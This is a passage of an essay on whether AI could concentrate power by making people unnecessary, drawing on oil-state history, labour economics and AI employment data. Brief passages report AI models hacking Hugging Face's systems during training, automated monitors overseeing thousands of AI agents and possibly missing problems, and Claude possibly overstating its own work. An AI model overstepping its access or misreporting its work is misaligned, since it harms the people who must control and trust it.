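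| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no extra precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |

Power centralisation had the third-highest chance of catastrophe among the five most severe risks. It was also one of only five of the 24 risks that stayed above 10% with precautions. Misalignment, the subject it supposedly dilutes, scored slightly lower both with and without precautions. The order is far from certain, since the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation without precautions runs from 12% to 25%. Precautions lowered its estimate by fewer points than that of any other risk in the table. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that develop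 AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts, whatever their field, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

These results are fairly good evidence that experts do not see power centralisation as less dangerous than misalignment, at least under the survey's broad definition of catastrophe. They provide little evidence about permanence, because that definition is so broad and the survey looked only five years ahead. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. They also found that experts disagreed more about the worst outcomes of power centralisation and misalignment than about risks such as cybercrime, which have a track record.

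### A test for a separate category

Listing everything bad that AI might do would make the list too long to use, but limiting it to extinction would leave out most pandemics. A workable test is to give a danger a separate entry if it has its own mechanism, evidence and remedies, and could be catastrophic. An entry that shares its mechanism, evidence and remedies with another is redundant. A danger that could not be catastrophic may still matter a great deal, but it belongs on a different list.

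AI systems learn biased lending from past decisions, auditors can detect it by comparing similar applicants, and regulators can order a bank to correct it. It fails only the test of severity. Yudkowsky was right to want another name for it, since it has no plausible route to a global catastrophe.

The hard question about power concentration is how it differs from misuse. A coup with AI soldiers is misuse by almost any definition. But Hadshar's economic route doesn't require anyone to intend harm, since people could sell useful products and grow rich enough to bypass governments. The two risks also require different evidence. Researchers study misuse by testing what a model would help a stranger do. To study power concentration, they would also have to find out how many soldiers or officials a government could do without, which they can't learn from testing a model alone.

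The remedies differ most. Developers guard against misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by keeping the most capable ones away from criminals. Neither helps much against someone who runs the company and can change what the model refuses, so other people have to be able to stop that person. Hadshar's definition of power concentration therefore passes the test, provided that AI could entrench a small group firmly enough for the result to be catastrophic. The survey's definition does less well because it overlaps so much with ordinary inequality.

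Gradual disempowerment has an even more distinctive mechanism, since it could happen without a plot and with every AI system doing what its owner asked. But the evidence for it is weaker. Cases such as Robodebt show software removing the discretion of individual officials, which is much less than a society no longer needing its people. The remedies are also less obvious, because there is no particular person to stop. Whether it would be catastrophic depends largely on whether people could reverse it. 80,000 Hours places it in a lower tier, which seems about right for now.

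Both entries rely on the claim that institutions treat people better when those institutions need them. No state has yet stopped needing people altogether, so the evidence has to come from times and places where rulers needed them less than usual.

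## Does being needed protect people? The historical evidence

An oil state can fund itself without much help from its people. An oil field that earns billions needs only a small workforce, and if the government owns the field, it gets the money without having to tax wages. If rulers look after people because they need them, governments funded by oil should on average treat people worse than governments funded by taxes.

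### Oil and democracy

The political scientist Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested part of this idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and estimated an equation that was roughly:

democracy = a + b₁ × (oil exports as a share of GDP) + b₂ × (income per person) + b₃ × (democracy five years earlier) + other factors

He also measured oil and income five years earlier, to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of dictatorship for a cause. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points because of oil alone.

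Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, and food exports were associated with slightly more democracy. This fits the dependence argument, because farming employs far more people than drilling for the same value of exports. But crops also bring governments less money, so the comparison can't separate the effect of needing workers from the effect of needing revenue. Governments that relied more on personal and company taxes were more democratic, which also fits the argument. Yet when Ross controlled for these taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers.

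The main weakness is that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. Researchers can account for some of these differences by comparing each country only with itself over time. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that such hidden differences explained the earlier results. They collected data going back to 1800 and followed each country as its income from resources rose and fell. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, more resource income seemed to go with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 had no clear pattern.

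Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. Hardly any oil was produced for most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when the governments of oil-producing countries took control. According to a study Andersen and Ross cite, this raised the state's share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Many oil states also became somewhat more democratic, so comparing them with their own past hid the difference.

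This timing is better evidence for the dependence argument than a simple link between oil and dictatorship would be. Countries had been producing oil for decades, and the difference appeared only after governments began to collect most of the money. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984.

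Much of the pattern may also come from one region. Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa have been mistaken for a worldwide curse. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) raises a related problem about the Arabian Peninsula. If oil helped small monarchies stay independent while those without it were absorbed by their neighbours, any list of today's states overrepresents monarchies with oil. In Ross's original study, accounting for the peninsula's distinctive features cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60%.

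In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy worldwide, but that the relationship varies widely between regions and institutions. In a later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) observed that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is mixed, and oil money seems to help dictators stay in power more reliably than it creates new ones.

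### Norway, Guyana and the Gulf

Norway has become very rich from oil and stayed democratic. The Norwegian Government's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) puts the state's expected petroleum income this year at 686 billion kroner, or more than 120,000 kroner per resident. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* argues that the country succeeded largely because it was a full democracy long before it found oil. Voters and a working parliament could decide what to do with the money.

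Institutions seem to matter elsewhere too. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found apparent evidence of a curse when they did not account for earlier institutions that promote democracy. Wealth may help as well. In Ross's first model, a $10 billion increase in yearly oil exports would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

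Norway is weaker evidence about a state that doesn't need its people, because it still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, chiefly taxes on work and spending. Norwegian voters have kept control of a very large windfall, but they have had economic leverage throughout.

Guyana started with much shakier institutions. ExxonMobil announced a huge discovery there in 2015, and after the 2020 election the president refused for five months to accept that he had lost. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) attributes the crisis to ethnic divisions, winner-take-all institutions and politicians' weak commitment to democracy, rather than to an oil curse. The paper draws on 11 interviews, documents and data, and notes that the crisis began before oil production was fully under way. Oil now provides over 37% of government revenue, but it has done so too briefly for Guyana to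 be strong evidence either way.

These studies mostly measure whether people can choose their government, not whether they live well. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait get free health care and schooling, and often an undemanding government job, although their rulers could manage without much of their work. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's residents and do most of the work, but have far fewer rights. If usefulness determined how people were treated, we would expect the foreigners to be treated better than the citizens.

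The citizens' comfort is not very secure, though. In 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament, and his government then stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, which they had little leverage to get back.

### Soldiers, miners and the rich

A ruler with oil revenue does not need taxpayers, but he still needs soldiers. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century because governments could move and feed them. In the late twentieth century, missiles and precision weapons made such armies less useful. Great powers therefore had only a fairly short period in which they needed millions of ordinary men to fight, and it overlaps with the period when many of those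 men gained the vote. The study explains the size of armies but does not test how governments treated the people in them.

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage came closer to testing whether being needed protects people. They followed top tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries and compared countries that mobilised a large part of their population for war with countries that did not. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, while countries that stayed out of the First World War, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, raised theirs much less. Extending the vote did not have a comparable effect by itself.

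Their explanation is about fairness. If a government conscripted poor men to fight while rich men profited from the war, it was hard to deny that the government should conscript wealth too. On this account, the need for soldiers gave ordinary people a persuasive argument, whether or not anyone threatened to stop fighting. The main weakness of this explanation is that most of the evidence comes from the two world wars, which also left governments desperate for money. Mass armies did not reliably bring better treatment either. Stalin needed tens of millions of soldiers to defeat Germany, and afterwards his government sent many who had survived German captivity to forced labour.

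Timothy Mitchell made a similar argument about energy in *Carbon Democracy* (2011). Around 1900, industrial countries ran on coal. Miners worked far from their supervisors, and the coal they dug moved along a few railway lines. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could together bring a country to a halt, and Mitchell credits them with much of the pressure that won the vote and social insurance. Oil needs fewer workers, and most of them work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines replace many railwaymen, and a tanker can change course if a strike closes a port. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its miners.

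*Carbon Democracy* is a history of selected cases and does not estimate how much democracy coal produced. Places with powerful miners usually also had big cities, newspapers and other unions, so it is hard to know how much the miners contributed. Germany had powerful miners and still became a dictatorship in 1933. Oil workers have sometimes had great leverage too. In late 1978, strikers in Iran cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to less than two million, which helped bring down the Shah. Oil revenue had made his government independent of most taxpayers but highly dependent on a few tens of thousands of workers. The workers' leverage did not give people control over the government that replaced his, which was not a democracy.

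### Votes and refusals

Rulers also have to worry about people who might overthrow them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained why a frightened elite would give away votes instead of money. Crowds are dangerous only some of the time, and the elite can break a promise to pay once the crowds go home, whereas the right to vote is harder to take back.

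Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution in one year out of four, and the elite offers them 10 whenever they do. The offer is worth 2.5 a year on average. If a revolution would be worth 5 a year to them after its costs, they should reject the offer and revolt. In general, promises fail when:

q × T < V

Here q is the chance of a threat in any year, T is the payment the elite makes when there is a threat, and V is the yearly value of a revolution. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because they can keep voting for redistribution after the threat has passed.

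Britain fits the theory that elites extend the vote when they fear revolution fairly well. Parliament passed the Reform Act of 1832 after serious riots, and the next one in 1867, a year after crowds tore down railings at Hyde Park. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions elsewhere in Europe to measure the threat each country's elite faced. They found that these revolutions made governments more likely to extend the vote. But politicians also extended it to gain supporters against their rivals, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without facing a revolution.

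Under this theory, votes are valuable because they outlast the threat that produced them, so citizens would not lose their influence as soon as rulers stopped fearing them. But Acemoglu and Robinson argued in a 2006 book that elites may overthrow democracy in a coup if they would gain more than they would lose. An army of machines could reduce those losses.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) measures what people can achieve by refusing to cooperate. It compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan thought nonviolent campaigns did better mostly because more people joined them, which made soldiers and officials more likely to change sides. However, organisers may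 choose peaceful methods more often where a government is already weak, and some movements that governments crushed early are missing from the data.

Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reported that both kinds of campaign had become less successful, with fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones succeeding since 2010. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% more recently. Chenoweth also thought organisers were relying too much on marches and too little on strikes and other ways of withholding cooperation. The decline came before AI could replace many workers or soldiers, so people's leverage can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

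Chenoweth once observed that no campaign had failed after 3.5% of the population actively took part. Two exceptions were later found, an uprising in Brunei in 1962 and the protests that began in Bahrain in 2011. Both countries are small monarchies with oil, and both rulers could call on foreign troops. British soldiers fought the rebels in Brunei, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to Bahrain. Bahrain's government had also recruited many of its police abroad, so protesters could not count on the police being their relatives and neighbours.

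### Useful people treated terribly

Slavery is the clearest evidence that being needed is not enough to protect people. Just before the American Civil War, nearly four million enslaved people lived in the United States, and the cotton that many of them picked made up more than half of the country's exports. Their owners needed their labor and used whips, patrols and the law to force them to work.

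In much of the Caribbean, sugar planters worked people so hard that deaths exceeded births, and bought replacements from Africa. The need for labour gave people very little protection, because planters had a reason to keep enough of them alive but could do without any particular person.

The Black Death made labour scarce across much of Europe, but peasants did not benefit everywhere. In England wages eventually rose, although landowners had persuaded the government to try to hold them down by law in 1351. In much of eastern Europe, lords responded over the following centuries by tying peasants to the land. Historians disagree about why the regions differed, but one important difference was how well lords could stop peasants from leaving. Lords had to compete for peasants who could leave, but if they could prevent peasants from leaving, their need for labour gave them a reason to use more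 coercion.

Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them. During the Civil War, about half a million enslaved people escaped to the Union side as its armies advanced. The historian W. E. B. Du Bois called this a general strike, because it deprived the Confederacy of labour and gave the Union workers and soldiers. They had been just as useful before the war but had much less chance of escaping.

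### People who are cared for without being useful

Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, who no longer produce much that others depend on, and on severely disabled people who never will. A government that thinks ahead has a reason to spend on children, since it will want workers in twenty years, but dying children get expensive treatment too.

A defender of the dependence argument can reply that people whose work is needed protect those whose work isn't. Parents and adult children work, pay taxes and vote, and would be furious with a government that let their relatives starve. Workers also have a reason to protect pensioners because they expect to grow old themselves. If this is right, pensioners are safe today because they have powerful allies, and those allies would lose their power if AI made working-age people unnecessary too.

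American poverty figures suggest that political power protects people more than future usefulness does. In 1966, 28.5% of Americans aged 65 and over were poor by the official measure, compared with 17.6% of children. By 2019, the rates were 8.9% and 14.4%. Children are future workers, but older people can vote, and they do so at high rates. This is only one country, and the official measure excludes some benefits that go to families with children. Still, a government that was only investing in its future workforce would be unlikely to have done so much more for retired people.

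Disabled people in Nazi Germany had lost the protection of elected government. In 1940 and 1941, the T4 programme gassed about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes. The selection forms recorded what work each patient could do. Families began to suspect what was happening, and in August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings in a sermon, warning that soldiers who came home disabled could be next. Hitler halted the gassing later that month. Historians generally think fear of wartime unrest contributed, although the programme had also reached its original target. Doctors went on killing patients by starvation and drugs, which were easier to hide. The regime needed the patients' relatives and loyal soldiers, and this restrained it, but only partly and too late for most of the victims.

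Family ties can't fully explain why people who produce nothing receive care, because democracies also look after severely disabled people who have no family. Voters gain very little from this beyond knowing that it happens. But rich countries spend only around 0.3% of their national income on aid to poorer countries, whose people neither vote in their elections nor pay them taxes, compared with around a fifth on pensions, health care and other social programmes, mostly for their own residents. Many voters believe that they owe more to fellow citizens, so leverage doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that people receive much less when they depend on goodwill alone than when they also have political power or close ties to people who have it.

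People who now rely on others for protection would have the most to fear if everyone's work lost its value at once. Working-age citizens could still support their parents and children out of taxes on AI if they kept an effective vote. But if they lost their votes as well as their jobs, nobody with leverage would be left to speak for the people who depend on them.

### From oil revenue to AI

The most oil-reliant state in Ross's 2001 list, Brunei, exported fuel worth 48% of its GDP. An economy run almost entirely by AI would be far outside the range anybody has studied. Ross estimated that a country with fuel exports worth 45% of GDP loses 1.5 points of democracy out of 10. At 90%, the loss would be 3 points if the harm grew in a straight line, but it might be 2 if the harm levelled off. If a ruler could safely abolish elections past some critical point, the country might lose nearly all its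 democracy at once. All three patterns could look much the same in the existing data.

Ross's model is poor evidence that oil's harm levels off as exports grow. It implies that each additional barrel does less harm in a country that already exports a lot of oil, but this follows from using the logarithm of income and measuring oil as a share of an economy that oil itself enlarges. Andersen and Ross suspect instead that dictators became able to resist democracy when their oil revenue passed a critical level, though they acknowledge they can't prove it.

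A ruler with oil money still depends on soldiers and officials, and must share the money with the soldiers. AI that replaced both taxpayers and soldiers could therefore have a larger effect than the two changes would have separately.

In other respects, the comparison with oil states may be too pessimistic. Many were poor and undemocratic when they struck oil, while the countries leading in AI include a long-established democracy, the United States. The money may also go to different people. Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy before the 1970s, while foreign companies still kept much of the profit. AI profits go first to companies, and a government that wanted to live on them would have to tax or seize them. Such a government would be less like Saudi Arabia's at first, although companies that rich could threaten democracy themselves.

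The historical evidence supports the dependence argument much better as a claim about influence than about welfare. Rulers with independent money tend to be harder to remove, but some treat their citizens generously. The evidence also suggests that the order of events matters considerably, since Norwegians had secure elections before the oil money arrived. People who still have both votes and economic leverage could use them to strengthen institutions before AI takes over much of the work.

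Bahrain is probably the closest precedent for a ruler who needs neither his people's taxes nor their willingness to police each other. Hundreds of thousands of Bahrainis protested, too many to ignore, but the government could defeat them with forces from elsewhere. This is a single case, and those forces were still people who could have refused to go.

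## How far AI can replace people, and how far it has

Bahrain's government overcame its own people's resistance by bringing in other people. AI could go further only if it did people's work well enough that nobody had to call them back. How much workers would then lose depends largely on how easily machines can replace them, which economists often describe with a short formula.

### Workers' share of output

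Suppose an economy produces its output Y with a quantity of machines K, including computers that run AI, and a quantity of human labour L:

Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of machines in production, and r measures how easily machines and people can replace each other. If r is 1, they are interchangeable, like two brands of petrol. Replacement gets harder as r falls, and below zero production needs some of each, like lorries and drivers. If employers compete for workers, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, so workers as a group receive:

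labour share = (1 − a)Lʳ / (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)

With a = 0.4 and one unit each of machines and labour, workers get 60% of output. The table shows what happens if the quantity of machines grows to 100 while a and L stay the same. (At r = 0, the formula for output becomes K^a × L^(1 − a).)

| Machines | r | Workers' share | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any value | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
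| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 40.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 13% | 21.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 60% | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 100 | −1 | 99% | 1.7 | 1.6 |

When r is −1, the economy resembles a haulage company with 100 lorries and one driver. An extra lorry is worth almost nothing to the company, so nearly all the income goes to the driver.

Total wages don't fall in any row. When r is 0.5, workers get only 13% of output but more than four times their original pay, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. With the same number of workers, wages fall in this model only if machines also take over tasks from people, which raises a. If r were 0.5, machines grew to 100 and a rose to 0.95, output would be 91 times its starting level, but wages would drop from 0.6 to about 0.48.

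How much the economy could produce without workers matters more for the dependence argument. With r at 0.5, a at 0.4 and 100 machines, it could still produce 16 units, about three-quarters of its output with workers. With r at −1, it could produce nothing without workers, however many machines it had.

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated it at 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing, which puts r below zero. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman compared countries and got about 1.25, which puts r slightly above zero. Both estimates cover ordinary machinery, so they are a poor guide to AI. Self-driving lorries, for example, don't need drivers, so an economy full of them would have a different r.

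### What economists expect

Writing in 2018, Korinek and Stiglitz treat AI that replaces workers as extra workers that companies can manufacture. Wages fall at first because more workers share the same buildings and equipment, whose owners gain what human workers lose. Investment in more equipment can bring wages back up, unless production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land. They argue that everyone could still gain if governments redistributed enough of the extra income.

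In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI gradually automates more complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, wages may rise forever. If there is a most complex task that people can do, wages collapse once AI can do it. In the formula above, automation raises a and investment raises K, so wages could also fall earlier if automation is faster than investment.

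Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. He divides work into bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages move towards the value of the computing power that could do the same job. If replacing a waiter would take computing power that could earn $8 an hour elsewhere, a restaurant has little reason to pay him much more than $8. Output eventually becomes the sum of what computing power and people each contribute, as when r is 1, and labour's share falls towards zero.

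Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), writes that much of today's work "may never be automated". But in his model, people can keep their jobs even though growth no longer depends on them. A waiter, for example, keeps his job because the computing power has better uses, and growth would continue if he went on strike. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, summarise the result as AGI decoupling economic growth from human labour. The model therefore supports the dependence argument even if most people keep working, but it describes the long run and doesn't predict when, or whether, AGI will arrive.

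The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly dispute how fast AI will replace people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the much slower process of organisations changing how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adapt to AI too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI systems.

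Their argument is strong for hospitals and ministries, where a mistake can kill somebody or break the law. It is weaker for businesses that face few rules and compete with start-ups that have no old routines to change. It also doesn't settle what happens in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, so a forty-year delay would give people time to prepare for disempowerment but would not rule it out.

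### Jobs and wages so far

The labour share is the most obvious place to look for a change. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of American GDP for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses a different method and covers only nonfarm businesses, reported about 54% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its figures began in 1947. But its measure had fallen below 60% by 2010, long before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain most of the decline. AI may have contributed to the latest decline, but the share also falls when profits rise for other reasons.

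*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group with the most such tasks.

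Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment in the jobs exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Slightly more than half of the gap is lost jobs, and the rest is growth that didn't happen. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The decline was mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it to help with their own work.

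Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a government household survey and didn't find it. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when most of that year's graduates were entering the job market. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports that 7.3% were unemployed. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that the rate ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% in the previous four summers. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't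 increase significantly in 2026 either.

Both studies can be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but now manages a shop has a job, so Fairlie and Wu count her as employed, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count one fewer young programmer. The household survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment was higher in jobs that can be done from home. But Brynjolfsson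 and colleagues still found a gap after accounting for remote work, and it has kept growing. The timing casts more doubt on AI as a cause of the early decline than of the recent decline. According to Employ America, a policy research group, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI.

Researchers also disagree about who is losing out. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the number of young workers and of workers without degrees fell in occupations exposed to AI, while the number of graduates rose. But the unemployment rate for graduates in those occupations also rose by 0.55 percentage points, which suggests that more of them were both starting and leaving such jobs.

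The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect of AI on total employment. In a survey cited by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, about a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, while almost half expected little or no change.

AI may create jobs later even if it is destroying some now. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, and compares employment at existing and new firms in 84 American industries from 1978 to 1998. If so, an early fall in hiring would look much the same whether or not new work eventually appeared.

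Employers still need people, since they employ more of them than in 2022. But if they come to need fewer and respond by hiring less, workers may find it hard to resist. A company that dismisses 500 people may face a strike or bad publicity, but 500 graduates it never hires don't meet each other and have no work to withhold.

### More code, slightly more software

Programming is one of the best tests of how far AI can replace people, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

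Developers who used every kind of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished versions. More new apps appeared in several of the largest app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

The gains shrink because people still have to check the code, combine it and decide what to release. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for everything else. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so a team could complete at most two-thirds more projects a year. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. In the formula above, that corresponds to an r of −3, at which people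 are essential.

This is the best evidence here that AI does not yet replace people even in work it does well. But it covers only software, mostly public code, and leaves out programs that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues also point out that the bottleneck could loosen if AI wrote code that needed less checking or took over later stages. That could happen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research results from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

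### Inside an AI company

AI companies have the best models and strong reasons to use them, so their own work probably shows how far AI could replace people elsewhere with today's technology. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

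Anthropic has an interest in these figures, and its own models helped produce them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it. If Claude tends to overstate its own contribution, the 26% is too high. If that bias is constant, it would affect the rise since February less.

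When AI leads a task, the work doesn't necessarily get much faster. Anthropic said in an August report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The Decoder reports that human code review had become the bottleneck, much as Demirer and colleagues found among developers on GitHub.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that people would increasingly supervise AI. People at Anthropic do, but automated systems now do much of the supervising too. Around 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checked every action they took and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work each week for further review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. Staff also see agents'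 work when they supervise them in their own jobs, but they may never hear of a problem that the automated systems miss.

### Production, administration and armed force

Routine administration is probably closer to running without people than any of the other main work a state or an economy needs them for. Much of it is reading documents, applying rules and writing replies, which language models can already do. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic calculated that Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, but also found that it succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Law is another obstacle. The European Union, for example, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. A government that respects such rules will keep officials longer than it technically needs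 them.

How far AI can replace people varies much more in production. Software may need few people before long, but food, housing and electricity depend on physical work in places that weren't designed for robots. South Korea has the most industrial robots per worker of any country, but it had only about one for every ten factory workers in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Even if AI wrote all the software, people would still have to build and repair the data centres, and electricians would have to fix the power lines until machines could.

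It is harder to judge how far AI can replace soldiers, or already has. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions with ground robots and drones and no infantry. But people steered those machines from a distance, and others loaded, moved and repaired them. Holding a city takes even more people, because somebody has to search buildings and guard prisoners.

A ruler would also need the machines to obey. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face's systems. A general whose machines might attack a target he had not chosen would have reason to keep some human soldiers. Most safety researchers are working to make AI do what its owners want, and progress on this would remove the obstacle for a dictator too.

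None of the three can yet run without people, but power could shift long before they can. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 officials and needs 8,000 of them to function, but only 2,000 would carry out an order to cancel an election. The order fails. If AI takes over enough of the work that the ministry needs only 5,000 officials, the order still fails, and officials seem as powerful as before. Once the ministry needs fewer than 2,000, the minister can dismiss everyone who might refuse, although AI has replaced only about four-fifths of the staff. The remaining officials could still stop the ministry by refusing to work, but the minister kept them because they would obey.

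The same reasoning applies to soldiers, except that a coup may need only a few loyal units. Replacing some soldiers with AI may therefore change who holds power sooner than partial replacement in the other two areas would, even though armed force may be the last of the three to run without people.

The expectation that AI will replace workers could also weaken them before it does. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies and individuals will invest less in skills that AI may soon have, which would make people even easier to replace. If firms hire few junior programmers now, they will have fewer experienced ones in ten years, when they might need them to check AI-written code. A shortage could give experienced programmers a lot of leverage for a while, as it has for other small groups whom employers could not replace. It could equally lead employers to have AI check the code, and few people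 would then be able to tell whether it was checking well.

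## Whether people would notice and push back

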